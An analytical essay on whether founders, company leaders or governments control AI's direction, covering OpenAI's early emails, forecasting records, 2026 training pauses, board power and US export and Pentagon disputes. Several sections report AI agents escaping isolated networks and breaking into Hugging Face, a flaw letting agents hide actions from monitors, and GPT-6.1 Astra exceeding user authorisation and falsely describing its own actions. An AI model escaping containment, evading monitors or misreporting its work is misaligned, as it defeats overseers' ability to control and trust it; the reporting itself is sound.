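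In the emails, OpenAI's founders also expected AGI to come from methods other than the one that produced ChatGPT. In January 2018, Brockman called self-play, in which programs improve by competing against each other, a credible path to AGI. OpenAI was using self-play to master the computer game Dota 2, and was teaching a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube. ChatGPT was instead built by training a network to predict the next word in huge amounts of text and then having people rate its answers. Google researchers published its underlying design, the transformer, in June 2017, but Sutskever's email a month later doesn't mention it.

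The bet on size later acquired better support. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues measured how a language model's prediction error L falls as the computing power C used to train it increases:

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times as much computing therefore cuts the error by about 11 per cent, provided the model and the data grow in proportion. The relationship held across a vast range of sizes, which made it reasonable to plan for larger models. But it predicts only how well a model guesses text, not which skills a model with a given error will have or what people will do with them.

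### How much money, and in what kind of company

In November 2015, Musk told Brockman to announce $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless compared to Google. He offered to cover whatever others did not provide. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reports that, according to OpenAI, the non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and just over $90 million from everyone else.

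OpenAI's founders kept finding that they needed more money. In July 2017, Sutskever thought AGI would ultimately take less than $10 billion of hardware. In January 2018, Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, wrote that Tesla was the only source he could see that might provide money on Google's scale within a decade. That December, Musk said OpenAI had no chance of mattering beside Google unless its execution and resources changed dramatically, and that it needed billions of dollars a year immediately. People often quote this as a failed prediction and leave out the condition. Musk understood the need for money better than most but didn't foresee where it would come from. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, and in January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced plans to spend up to $500 billion on data centres over four years.

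OpenAI's plans for its structure changed repeatedly, as did its budget. Before OpenAI started, Musk had suggested an ordinary company with a non-profit beside it, but the founders chose a non-profit alone. On 21 July 2017, after Musk sent round a news article about China, Brockman proposed that OpenAI remain a non-profit until the end of the year, become a for-profit in 2018, and later become a government project, for which he gave the date as "when: ??". Talks on the for-profit collapsed in September because Sutskever and Brockman feared that Musk could end up with absolute control of AGI. They also told Altman that "we don't know how structure decisions will play out over the next month". The founders then considered selling digital tokens to the public, but abandoned the idea.

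In March 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit arm under the non-profit's control and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their money. Its draft announcement said the company would focus on new technology, not commercial products, and hoped to work out how to make money only after creating safe AGI. The next year, OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3. In 2025, it removed the cap and turned the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which must consider a public purpose as well as profit. The non-profit formally remained in control.

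Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity. On 18 May 2026, a nine-person jury in Oakland unanimously found that he had sued too late, so it never had to decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise. The time limits were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment (Free Press Journal, *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*). The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed his claims (Los Angeles Times, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*, 2026). An antitrust question remained open (SFist, *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case*, 2026), and Musk said he would appeal. OpenAI maintains in *The truth Elon left out* that Musk agreed in 2017 that a for-profit would come next. The emails support this to a point, but they don't show that he agreed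 to the company OpenAI later became.

### What the founders missed about society

The published emails contain little about jobs, schools or elections. Sutskever and Brockman admitted to Musk in September 2017 that "we have not been seriously considering the implications of success", because doing so had seemed hubristic.

The builders clearly foresaw one danger. OpenAI warned in its charter of April 2018 that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for safety precautions. It promised to stop competing with any responsible project that was close to building AGI, and to help it instead. In September 2026, the heads of several laboratories were complaining of much the same race. But Altman and his colleagues had helped to start it, because he had founded OpenAI to build AGI before Google did.

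They foresaw public demand less well. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a research preview. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in the *Atlantic* a year later that employees had bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000. It had a million users in five days. Anthropic later underestimated demand too, with far more evidence available. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that the company had planned its computing capacity for tenfold growth a year, while revenue and usage in the first quarter grew at an annual rate of about eightyfold. At that rate they would triple in three months, while the plan allowed for less than a doubling. Amodei had co-written the scaling paper, so he almost certainly expected the models to improve.

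### China's plan for 2030

The article that Musk sent round in July 2017 was about the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which China's State Council had published the day before. Under the plan, by 2020 China was to keep pace with the world's leaders in AI and have a core AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan (about $22 billion at the time). By 2025, it was to lead in some technologies and have a core industry worth over 400 billion yuan, along with its first laws and safety assessments for AI. By 2030, it was to be the world's main centre of AI innovation, with a core industry worth over 1 trillion yuan.

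China passed the financial target for 2025 early. Officials claimed more than 400 billion yuan by 2022, and Chinese estimates for 2024 range from about 700 billion to 900 billion. That wide range suggests the total depends heavily on which companies count as AI companies, so passing the target early is weak evidence of good planning.

The technical target is harder to judge. In a test where users compare answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025, according to Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2025. In *Full Stack* (2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, Kyle Chan and colleagues judged that state support would probably speed up Chinese progress, but that American limits on chip exports were holding it back. The Chinese government had not anticipated those limits, which began in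 2022, and its plan did not single out large language models. Alibaba, one of the companies the government chose in 2017 to lead national AI projects, now makes widely used models. DeepSeek, whose R1 model startled American investors in January 2025, grew out of a hedge fund and was not one of the chosen companies.

The Chinese plan and the founders' records look uneven when set side by side.

| Subject | Who and when | Forecast or plan | What happened |
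|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Legg, 2011 | AGI, most likely in the second half of the 2020s | Not yet due |
| Capability | Sutskever, 2017 | Robotics solved by 2020 | Still unsolved |
| Capability | Brockman, 2018 | OpenAI on course to solve safety, in broad strokes, within three years | In 2023, OpenAI gave itself four more years for a similar goal |
| Capability | Altman, December 2018 | Short stories and a good dialogue bot in 2019 | Passable stories in 2019, ChatGPT in 2022 |
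| Capability | China, 2017 | World's main AI innovation centre by 2030 | Not yet due |
| Money | Musk, 2015 | $1 billion for OpenAI | About $135 million as a non-profit |
| Money | Sutskever, 2017 | AGI for under $10 billion of hardware | Far larger spending, and no agreement that AGI exists |
| Money | China, 2017 | Core industry above 400 billion yuan by 2025 | Passed by 2022, on official figures |
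| Structure | Brockman, 2017 | For-profit in 2018, then a government project | For-profit arm in 2019, no government project |
| Structure | Brockman, 2018 | 900 staff by the end of 2020 | About 375 in January 2023 |
| Social effects | OpenAI, 2018 | Danger of a race without time for safety | Laboratory heads described such a race in 2026 |
| Social effects | OpenAI staff, 2022 | At most 100,000 ChatGPT users in a week | A million in five days |

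### Whether outsiders saw further

If the founders had been following a private plan, they should have forecast AI much better than people who had no part in it. Some outsiders did about as well. In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of AI's future. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 of its predictions and found 19 right, nine partly right or ambiguous, and seven wrong. Seven of the nine predictions for 2022 were fully right, compared with seven of the 16 for 2024. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by a later collaborator of his, notes that American chip controls and an AI that beat people at the board game Diplomacy came earlier than Kokotajlo expected, and that the wave of AI propaganda he predicted did not arrive.

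Kokotajlo and several colleagues followed this in April 2025 with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In February 2026 they graded their own forecasts in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, and estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. The best score on a test of software repairs had reached 74.5 per cent by mid-2025, when they had predicted 85. OpenAI's revenue slightly beat their forecast. They had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but estimated the actual lead at two months at most.

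Their estimate of the pace has since risen. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put it at 70 to 90 per cent in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that reality was five months ahead of the scenario in how much AI speeds up AI research. They inferred the speed-up from an estimate that the testing organisation METR had made for Anthropic. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4 per cent. The result covers only one company's speed-up, so it does not show how the scenario as a whole is holding up, and the surprise is also evidence against their model.

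Expert panels have mostly underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a large panel, asked how well AI would do on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected a score of 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030, but a model reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute said the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the laboratory leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence. The leaders have been closer than the panel on test scores, but that doesn't show they are right about superintelligence, and nobody can check those forecasts yet.

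Forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated AI revenue. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, a forecaster who had registered predictions for 2025 reported being somewhat too optimistic about test scores and much too pessimistic about revenue. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that AI revenue would reach a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026. *How did Leopold do* put the best figure in March 2026 at $60 billion.

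### A plan, a direction or luck

Kokotajlo's essay and OpenAI's emails get so much attention partly because they turned out well. Suppose twenty laboratories had each tried a different route to powerful AI in 2015, each with a one in ten chance of success. The chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.9^20, or 88 per cent, and the winner's old emails would look prophetic even if nobody had known which route would work. A complete record corrects for this by including the predictions that failed. The State of AI Report, an annual review, publishes about ten predictions each year for the following twelve months and grades them all. Of its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, 33 came fully true.

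Founders whose bets failed rarely leave records that people read. Vicarious, a Californian company, also started in 2010 with the aim of building human-level AI, and its investors included Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. It tried to copy principles of the brain, and in 2022 Alphabet bought it to help with industrial robots. Governments have also made bets that failed. In 1982, Japan began a ten-year plan to build "fifth generation" computers that could reason, but the project ended with little commercial success.

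OpenAI's own archive is more useful than a list of successes because it also includes bets that failed. The founders kept aiming to build AGI, preferably before Google, and kept looking for better researchers and more computers. They changed their minds about the technical route, the cost, the legal form and the products, often in response to the latest news. On 31 January 2018, Karpathy sent Musk a chart showing that Google had submitted far more papers to a conference than any other institution. Forty-two minutes later, Musk wrote to his co-founders that OpenAI was on a path of certain failure.

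The record therefore fits founders who kept a general direction while constantly revising their plans much better than founders who carried out a fixed plan. Luck also mattered, because OpenAI built its most important product on the transformer, a design that its main rival had made freely available. But the founders had hired people who recognized the transformer's uses, and by 2017 they were already looking for the money to make it larger. Someone who had read all the founders' emails in 2018 could have guessed that OpenAI would try to build very large systems, but would probably have expected those systems to play games.

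## The case that company leaders control AI's direction

OpenAI's founders kept changing their plans, but only a handful of people had to agree to each change. Those who think company leaders control AI believe the industry still works this way. At each leading American company, a few executives decide which model to train next, how much computing power it gets, when to release it to customers and with what safeguards, and they rarely need outside permission.

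They can also start enormous projects. In October 2025, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company would build an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully autonomous researcher by March 2028. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*, they had committed OpenAI to spending about $1.4 trillion on infrastructure. That would pay for roughly 30 gigawatts of computing, about the output of thirty large nuclear reactors. In September 2026, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had built the intern.

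A few identifiable people made choices with enormous effects, a pattern Mills would have recognised. But control, as Rosenbacke and colleagues define it, also requires someone who can stop a thing in time, so what the leaders stopped is better evidence of their control.

### Four decisions in 2026

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, two OpenAI models escaped from an isolated part of the company's network, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had suspended for two weeks the training that prepares its newest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Its new precautions include monitoring, which OpenAI says uses about 20 per cent as much computing as the monitored models, according to a report in the Russian magazine Профиль, *OpenAI на 2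 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*. The company also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects and moved the engineers to security work, Brockman says in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

OpenAI stopped again on 20 September, this time pausing the training and testing of its most capable models, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. Some escaped, moved from one system to another and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

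Outsiders could confirm only part of this. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, had found a flaw that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) noted in October that the two groups had not verified the fixes.

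On 28 September, while training was still on hold, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said Astra fell short in keeping to what users had authorised and in telling them what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some tests the model gave a false account of its own actions. OpenAI announced the cancellation a day before its annual developers' conference. The commercial loss was probably modest, because the company had released two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before (Israel National News, *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*). By early December, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was calling GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model.

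Anthropic made the fourth decision. On 30 November, Amodei announced that it would postpone pre-training, the first stage of building a model, for its next model from November to January. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if he was not satisfied with progress on safety. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay and the company wanted more time for security and alignment, which means making a model behave as people intend. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research into making later models more capable. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

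Shareholders did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, raising a record $81 billion, and they rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sharp criticism of the announcement, points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to Amodei, and that Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. Anthropic probably gave up more through a less publicised decision earlier in the year, when it held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later wrote that this had likely lost the company a good part of a lead of several months.

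The companies seem to have made all four decisions on their own. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for cancelling the release but argues that a private company should not make that decision. He assumes that company leaders do decide, which supports the case that they have control.

### Who can overrule a leader

Whether an executive controls a company depends partly on who can dismiss him. The answer differs a great deal between companies.

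| Leader | Company | Who can overrule him |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | A board that the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints; the Foundation's safety committee can halt a release |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | A board, most of whose members the Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | In practice nobody: he had about 61 per cent of the votes in 2025 |
| Elon Musk | xAI, part of SpaceX since February 2026 | In practice nobody: he has most of the votes in SpaceX |
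| Demis Hassabis | Google DeepMind | Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who together have just over half the votes |

OpenAI had considered freeing the company from the non-profit's control, but after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, it said in May 2025 that the non-profit would keep control. When OpenAI completed its restructuring that October, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26 per cent of the company's shares and Microsoft held about 27 per cent. The Foundation's power comes more from its right to appoint and remove the company's directors than from its shares. Its safety committee, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can also block the release of a model. But at first almost all of the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company board they were supposed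 to oversee.

Anthropic's founders put people with no financial stake in the company in charge of its trust. Under the original terms, which Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. If a similar clause applies to the listed company, the trust's independence depends on shareholders, many of whom bought in only recently and may care mostly about returns. Nobody outside Anthropic has seen the trustees confront Amodei over a model, so it is hard to judge how much power they have in practice.

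A famous founder can have much less authority than he seems to, and Hassabis is an example. He sold DeepMind to Google in 2014 on condition that its work would not serve military purposes. DeepMind then spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, which Google refused in 2021. Zvi wrote in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* (July 2026) that Google had agreed to let the American military use its models for almost anything the government wanted, including autonomous weapons. This is a commentator's account, and the terms may be narrower than he suggests. Even so, it is hard to say that Hassabis controls what happens to DeepMind's models if Google can give up the condition he cared about most.

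### Altman's dismissal and return

The best test of a board's power came at OpenAI. On 17 November 2023, four of the non-profit's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned the same day. The four directors were Sutskever; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

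The directors were entitled to do this because the non-profit controlled the company and its investors had no vote. Microsoft had promised about $13 billion but had no seat on the board, and learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

The directors said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. Toner said in 2024 that the board had learned about ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. She also said he had tried to push her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. Sutskever testified in October 2025, in Musk's lawsuit, that he had written a 52-page memorandum accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. Much of it relied on material from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.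 He sent it to the three outside directors as a disappearing email because he feared Altman would find a way to suppress it.

Over the weekend, the directors lost control of events. Investors pressed them to take Altman back. A planned sale of employees' shares, at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, was now in doubt. Murati, the interim chief executive, also wanted Altman to return. On Sunday night the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. They also asked Anthropic about a merger that would have put Amodei in charge, but the talks soon ended.

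Hours after Shear's appointment, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory at Microsoft. By the end of Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. Microsoft had assured the staff it had jobs for all of them. Sutskever signed the letter and wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.

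Late on Tuesday, the two sides reached an agreement. Altman became chief executive again, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers. Altman had to accept an outside investigation and temporarily go without a board seat. After the investigators concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal, he rejoined the board.

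The employees' threat to resign decided the matter. Microsoft made it believable by offering to hire all of them, an option that most employees who threaten to resign together don't have. Microsoft also had the necessary computers and a licence to much of OpenAI's technology. The directors could still have refused, but they would probably have been left with very few staff. They also weakened their position by not explaining the dismissal, which gave the staff little reason to side with them.

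Mills thought that powerful men would be powerless without their posts. Altman lost his post on a Friday but still had most of his power the following Monday, because so many people expected to do better with him than without him. This makes him look stronger than the board, but his power depended on employees and on Microsoft, either of whom might want something different next time. By Dahl's standard, this is a single win, and a chief executive who regularly defeated his board would be better evidence, but few boards have challenged their chief executives since.

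### What the leaders say about their own power

Company leaders themselves deny that they control the direction of AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a large group of misbehaving agents could do. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over computers across the whole internet.

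Amodei proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators with much the same access as employees would check whether each company kept its safety promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei argued that the other two required cooperation from the rest of the industry or the rest of the world.

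Altman agreed within hours and promised to admit evaluators too. Two days later, in Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he went further than Amodei in saying that the companies need not wait for a law, or for an exemption from competition rules, before they begin to reassure the public. OpenAI was already writing a "safety case", a reasoned argument that a training run would be safe, before runs it expected to make a model much more capable. He thought the companies most clearly needed governments for international coordination.

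In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November), Amodei (2026) called on Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. One such limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. He also wanted a general power to hold back models whose safeguards lag behind their abilities. He argued that only a law could make every company comply. He still thought that stopping AI development was neither possible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

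Altman and Brockman published their own essay the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far machine intelligence may exceed human intelligence, and said that companies should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new threshold. To locate the thresholds, they suggested using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the prediction error in the scaling law of Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, so it is easy to compute but no better than that law as a guide to a model's skills. Altman and Brockman also complained of making safety decisions without knowing whether their rivals met similar standards, and said that cautious companies should not have to fall behind, though they did not say outright that one company cannot slow the field.

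Hassabis replied more briefly that day. VandeHei and Allen's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that he endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global agreement that humans must always control AI, and said he looked forward to working with governments. He had been more direct at a summit in Delhi in February. When asked whether he could slow development to give safety researchers more time, he said his company could contribute but was only one participant among many, according to Malay Mail's *Google’s AI boss calls for urgent research into threats* (2026). In July, he had asked for an American standards body that would see new models 30 days before release. According to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action*, the plan would start as voluntary, but companies would have to pass the body's tests to sell in the United States once the tests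 had proved reliable.

### Anthropic's lost pledge

Anthropic had once committed, in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause training if its models became dangerous faster than it could build safeguards, even if no other company paused. Amodei hoped that rivals would copy the policy and that governments would eventually make it law. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did publish similar policies, as TIME's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company* reported in 2024.

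On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that dropped the promise. The company would now hold back only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that Anthropic would help nobody by stopping training while others carried on.

The change can support either side. Anthropic's leaders rewrote their most important safety rule without asking anyone outside for permission, as people in control of a company can. Yet they said their rivals had left them no choice. That reason looks less compelling after November, when Anthropic decided it could accept a six-week delay even though it was still only months ahead of its rivals at best. Six weeks is much less than an open-ended pause, but competition evidently leaves company leaders some room to slow down, and they decide how much of it to use.

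Critics think the talk of powerlessness is convenient. In July, The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) recorded the complaint that the industry was asking Washington to stop work the industry could stop itself. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentions the suspicion that Amodei's first essay was marketing for the share listing, though he chooses to take Amodei at his word. Others suspect that the industry wants rules only large companies can afford. Tech Trenches makes the most practical objection, that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone judges whether it has made enough progress in between. Anthropic's products meanwhile came out on schedule, including two new models ten days before the listing.

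The leaders are probably right that their rivals would carry on without them, but that does not explain every choice inside their own companies. Anthropic wants the law to require a wait of at least 60 days before a model helps build its successor, but has set itself a wait of 14 days. Competition may well explain why it did not choose 60, but hardly explains why it could not let an outsider check that it keeps to the 14. Altman had already conceded in September that companies need no law to begin earning trust.

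### Starting, stopping and reversing

Inside their own companies, leaders can start almost anything they can pay for, and they can stop things at least for a while. In 2026 they halted training twice, once for 11 days and once for two weeks, delayed a training run by six weeks, cancelled a release and held back a model for about four months. None of this has shown that a chief executive could keep a frontier company idle for a year. Zuckerberg and Musk would have the best chance, because nobody can outvote them.

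Their pauses also fall short of the proof that Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for. OpenAI's September pause had dates, and OpenAI did stop. But it announced the results itself, and its leaders didn't quantify the competitive harm they mentioned. Evaluators embedded in the companies could supply the missing evidence. According to Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the companies have so far let evaluators in but not given them quite the same access as employees, partly to protect trade secrets.

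One leader can speed up the whole field much more easily than he can slow it down. In the summer of 2022, Anthropic had the first Claude, a chatbot far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen. He held it back for more safety testing because he feared setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. Amodei's restraint probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars and delayed the race by a few months at most. Altman's decision to release ChatGPT had a larger effect, though with two such chatbots built, someone would probably have released one soon.

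The September pause did not visibly slow OpenAI's rivals either. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI stopped training and ten days after Amodei asked the industry to slow down. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna during the pause, which covered training and testing but not the sale of finished models.

Leaders have more influence over each other's safeguards. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies then take much more interest in those practices. He has an obvious reason to believe this, but other companies did copy Anthropic's scaling policy, and OpenAI matched his promise of evaluators the day he made it. He also admits his method works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

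Company leaders find a decision harder to reverse the further its effects have spread. OpenAI can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but a company that has published a model's files cannot recall the copies. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. It could retrain the agents and close the gaps they had used, but not undo what they had done on other people's systems.

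## The case that governments have the final say over AI

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic halted training or held back models when their own leaders decided to. But a government can stop a company even if its leaders object. It makes the laws under which the company exists, and its courts enforce the company's contracts. It can refuse visas to researchers and permits to data centres, block exports, search offices, and buy from the company's competitors instead. OpenAI's restructuring required talks with the attorneys general of two American states.

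Governments have also controlled whole technologies. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the federal government owned the country's fissile material and the plants that made it, and private firms could not own a reactor until Congress changed the law in 1954. But the government already controlled the technology because it had built the atomic bomb itself. Frontier AI was built by private companies, so governments have had to find ways to exert power over them.

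### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It added safeguards against dangerous requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a more restricted model, Mythos 5. On 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order about both models, according to the Estonian site am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026). The order used export-control law to bar all foreign nationals from the models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company had no way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Fable 5 was unavailable for about 18 days.

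Anthropic therefore chose the worldwide shutdown, but only because it had no other quick way to obey. The government cited national security, and Anthropic gave a more specific explanation. In a statement quoted in Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* (2026), it said it understood that officials had learned of a way to get round the model's safeguards. It said it had seen a demonstration that found a few minor software flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to the whole industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic had an interest in playing down the flaw, and outsiders cannot easily check its account.

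The case satisfies one of Dahl's conditions for a test of power, because the two sides openly wanted different things. The government won within a day, using an existing law. The victory was clumsy, because American hospitals and banks lost a model that the order allowed their American staff to use. British customers lost it too, and Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, responded by raising the issue of technological sovereignty. His government had no part in the decision, so the episode is evidence that one government has power over AI and that most others have little.

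### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense in July 2025, but the two sides then disagreed over terms of use. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. In February 2026, President Trump and his defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused the company of endangering national security. The government declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon remove a company's products from its systems and forbid contractors to use them in Pentagon work.

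The Pentagon had relied on two legal grounds, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. That ruling did not necessarily settle the other, which an appeals court in Washington upheld on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse military tasks the contract allowed. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law concerns "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

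Neither side got what it originally wanted. The Pentagon could drop Claude, but it did not get Anthropic to remove the restrictions, and Anthropic lost a customer. The ruling did not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government, and two months later the company raised a record sum on the stock market. Google had reportedly accepted much broader military use of its models. The Pentagon's buying power so had more effect on which company supplied the armed forces than on what Anthropic was willing to build.

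### Chips for China

The United States has used export controls on AI chips longer than any other lever, and has reversed itself repeatedly.

| Date | American decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Bars exports of the most advanced AI chips to China | Nvidia designs slower chips for Chinese customers |
| October 2023 | Extends the ban to those chips | Nvidia designs another, the H20 |
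| January 2025 | Sets limits on chip exports to most of the world | The Trump administration scraps the rule in May, before companies have to comply |
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20 | Nvidia takes a $4.5 billion charge |
| Summer 2025 | Lets H20 sales resume, in return for 15 per cent of the revenue | Chinese officials discourage companies from buying |
| December 2025 | Agrees to sales of the more powerful H200, for 25 per cent of the revenue | Officials license nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips by May 2026, but none has shipped by then |
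| November 2026 | Restricts Chinese developers' use of rented chips abroad | Too early to tell |

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the licences cover 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, although the Pentagon now counts both firms among China's military companies. One likely reason that nothing shipped is that Beijing blocked the imports. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese customs authorities had told their officers not to let the H200 in. Either the exporting or the importing government can block a sale across a border.

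Nvidia responded to the controls by redesigning its products and lobbying, and never openly defied them. In 2025, Congress considered the Gain AI Act, which would have given American buyers first claim on advanced chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, and the measure was dropped from the annual defence bill. Weeks later, Nvidia received permission to sell the H200. According to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, Gregory Meeks, a senior Democrat, has also asked about a reported $25 million gift from Nvidia towards the new White House ballroom, which he says came months before that permission. The order of events does not prove that the gift influenced policy.

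Huang resigned from Nvidia in November 2026 over a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer suspected of helping to get restricted chips into China. American officials suspected that she worked for Chinese intelligence, which Huang says he never believed. Nvidia's directors said they did not intend to bring him back, but reinstated him 11 days after his resignation, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed them to. Trump and Vance had remarkable influence over who runs the world's most important chip designer, though they used it to help a man the president liked and not to advance any evident policy.

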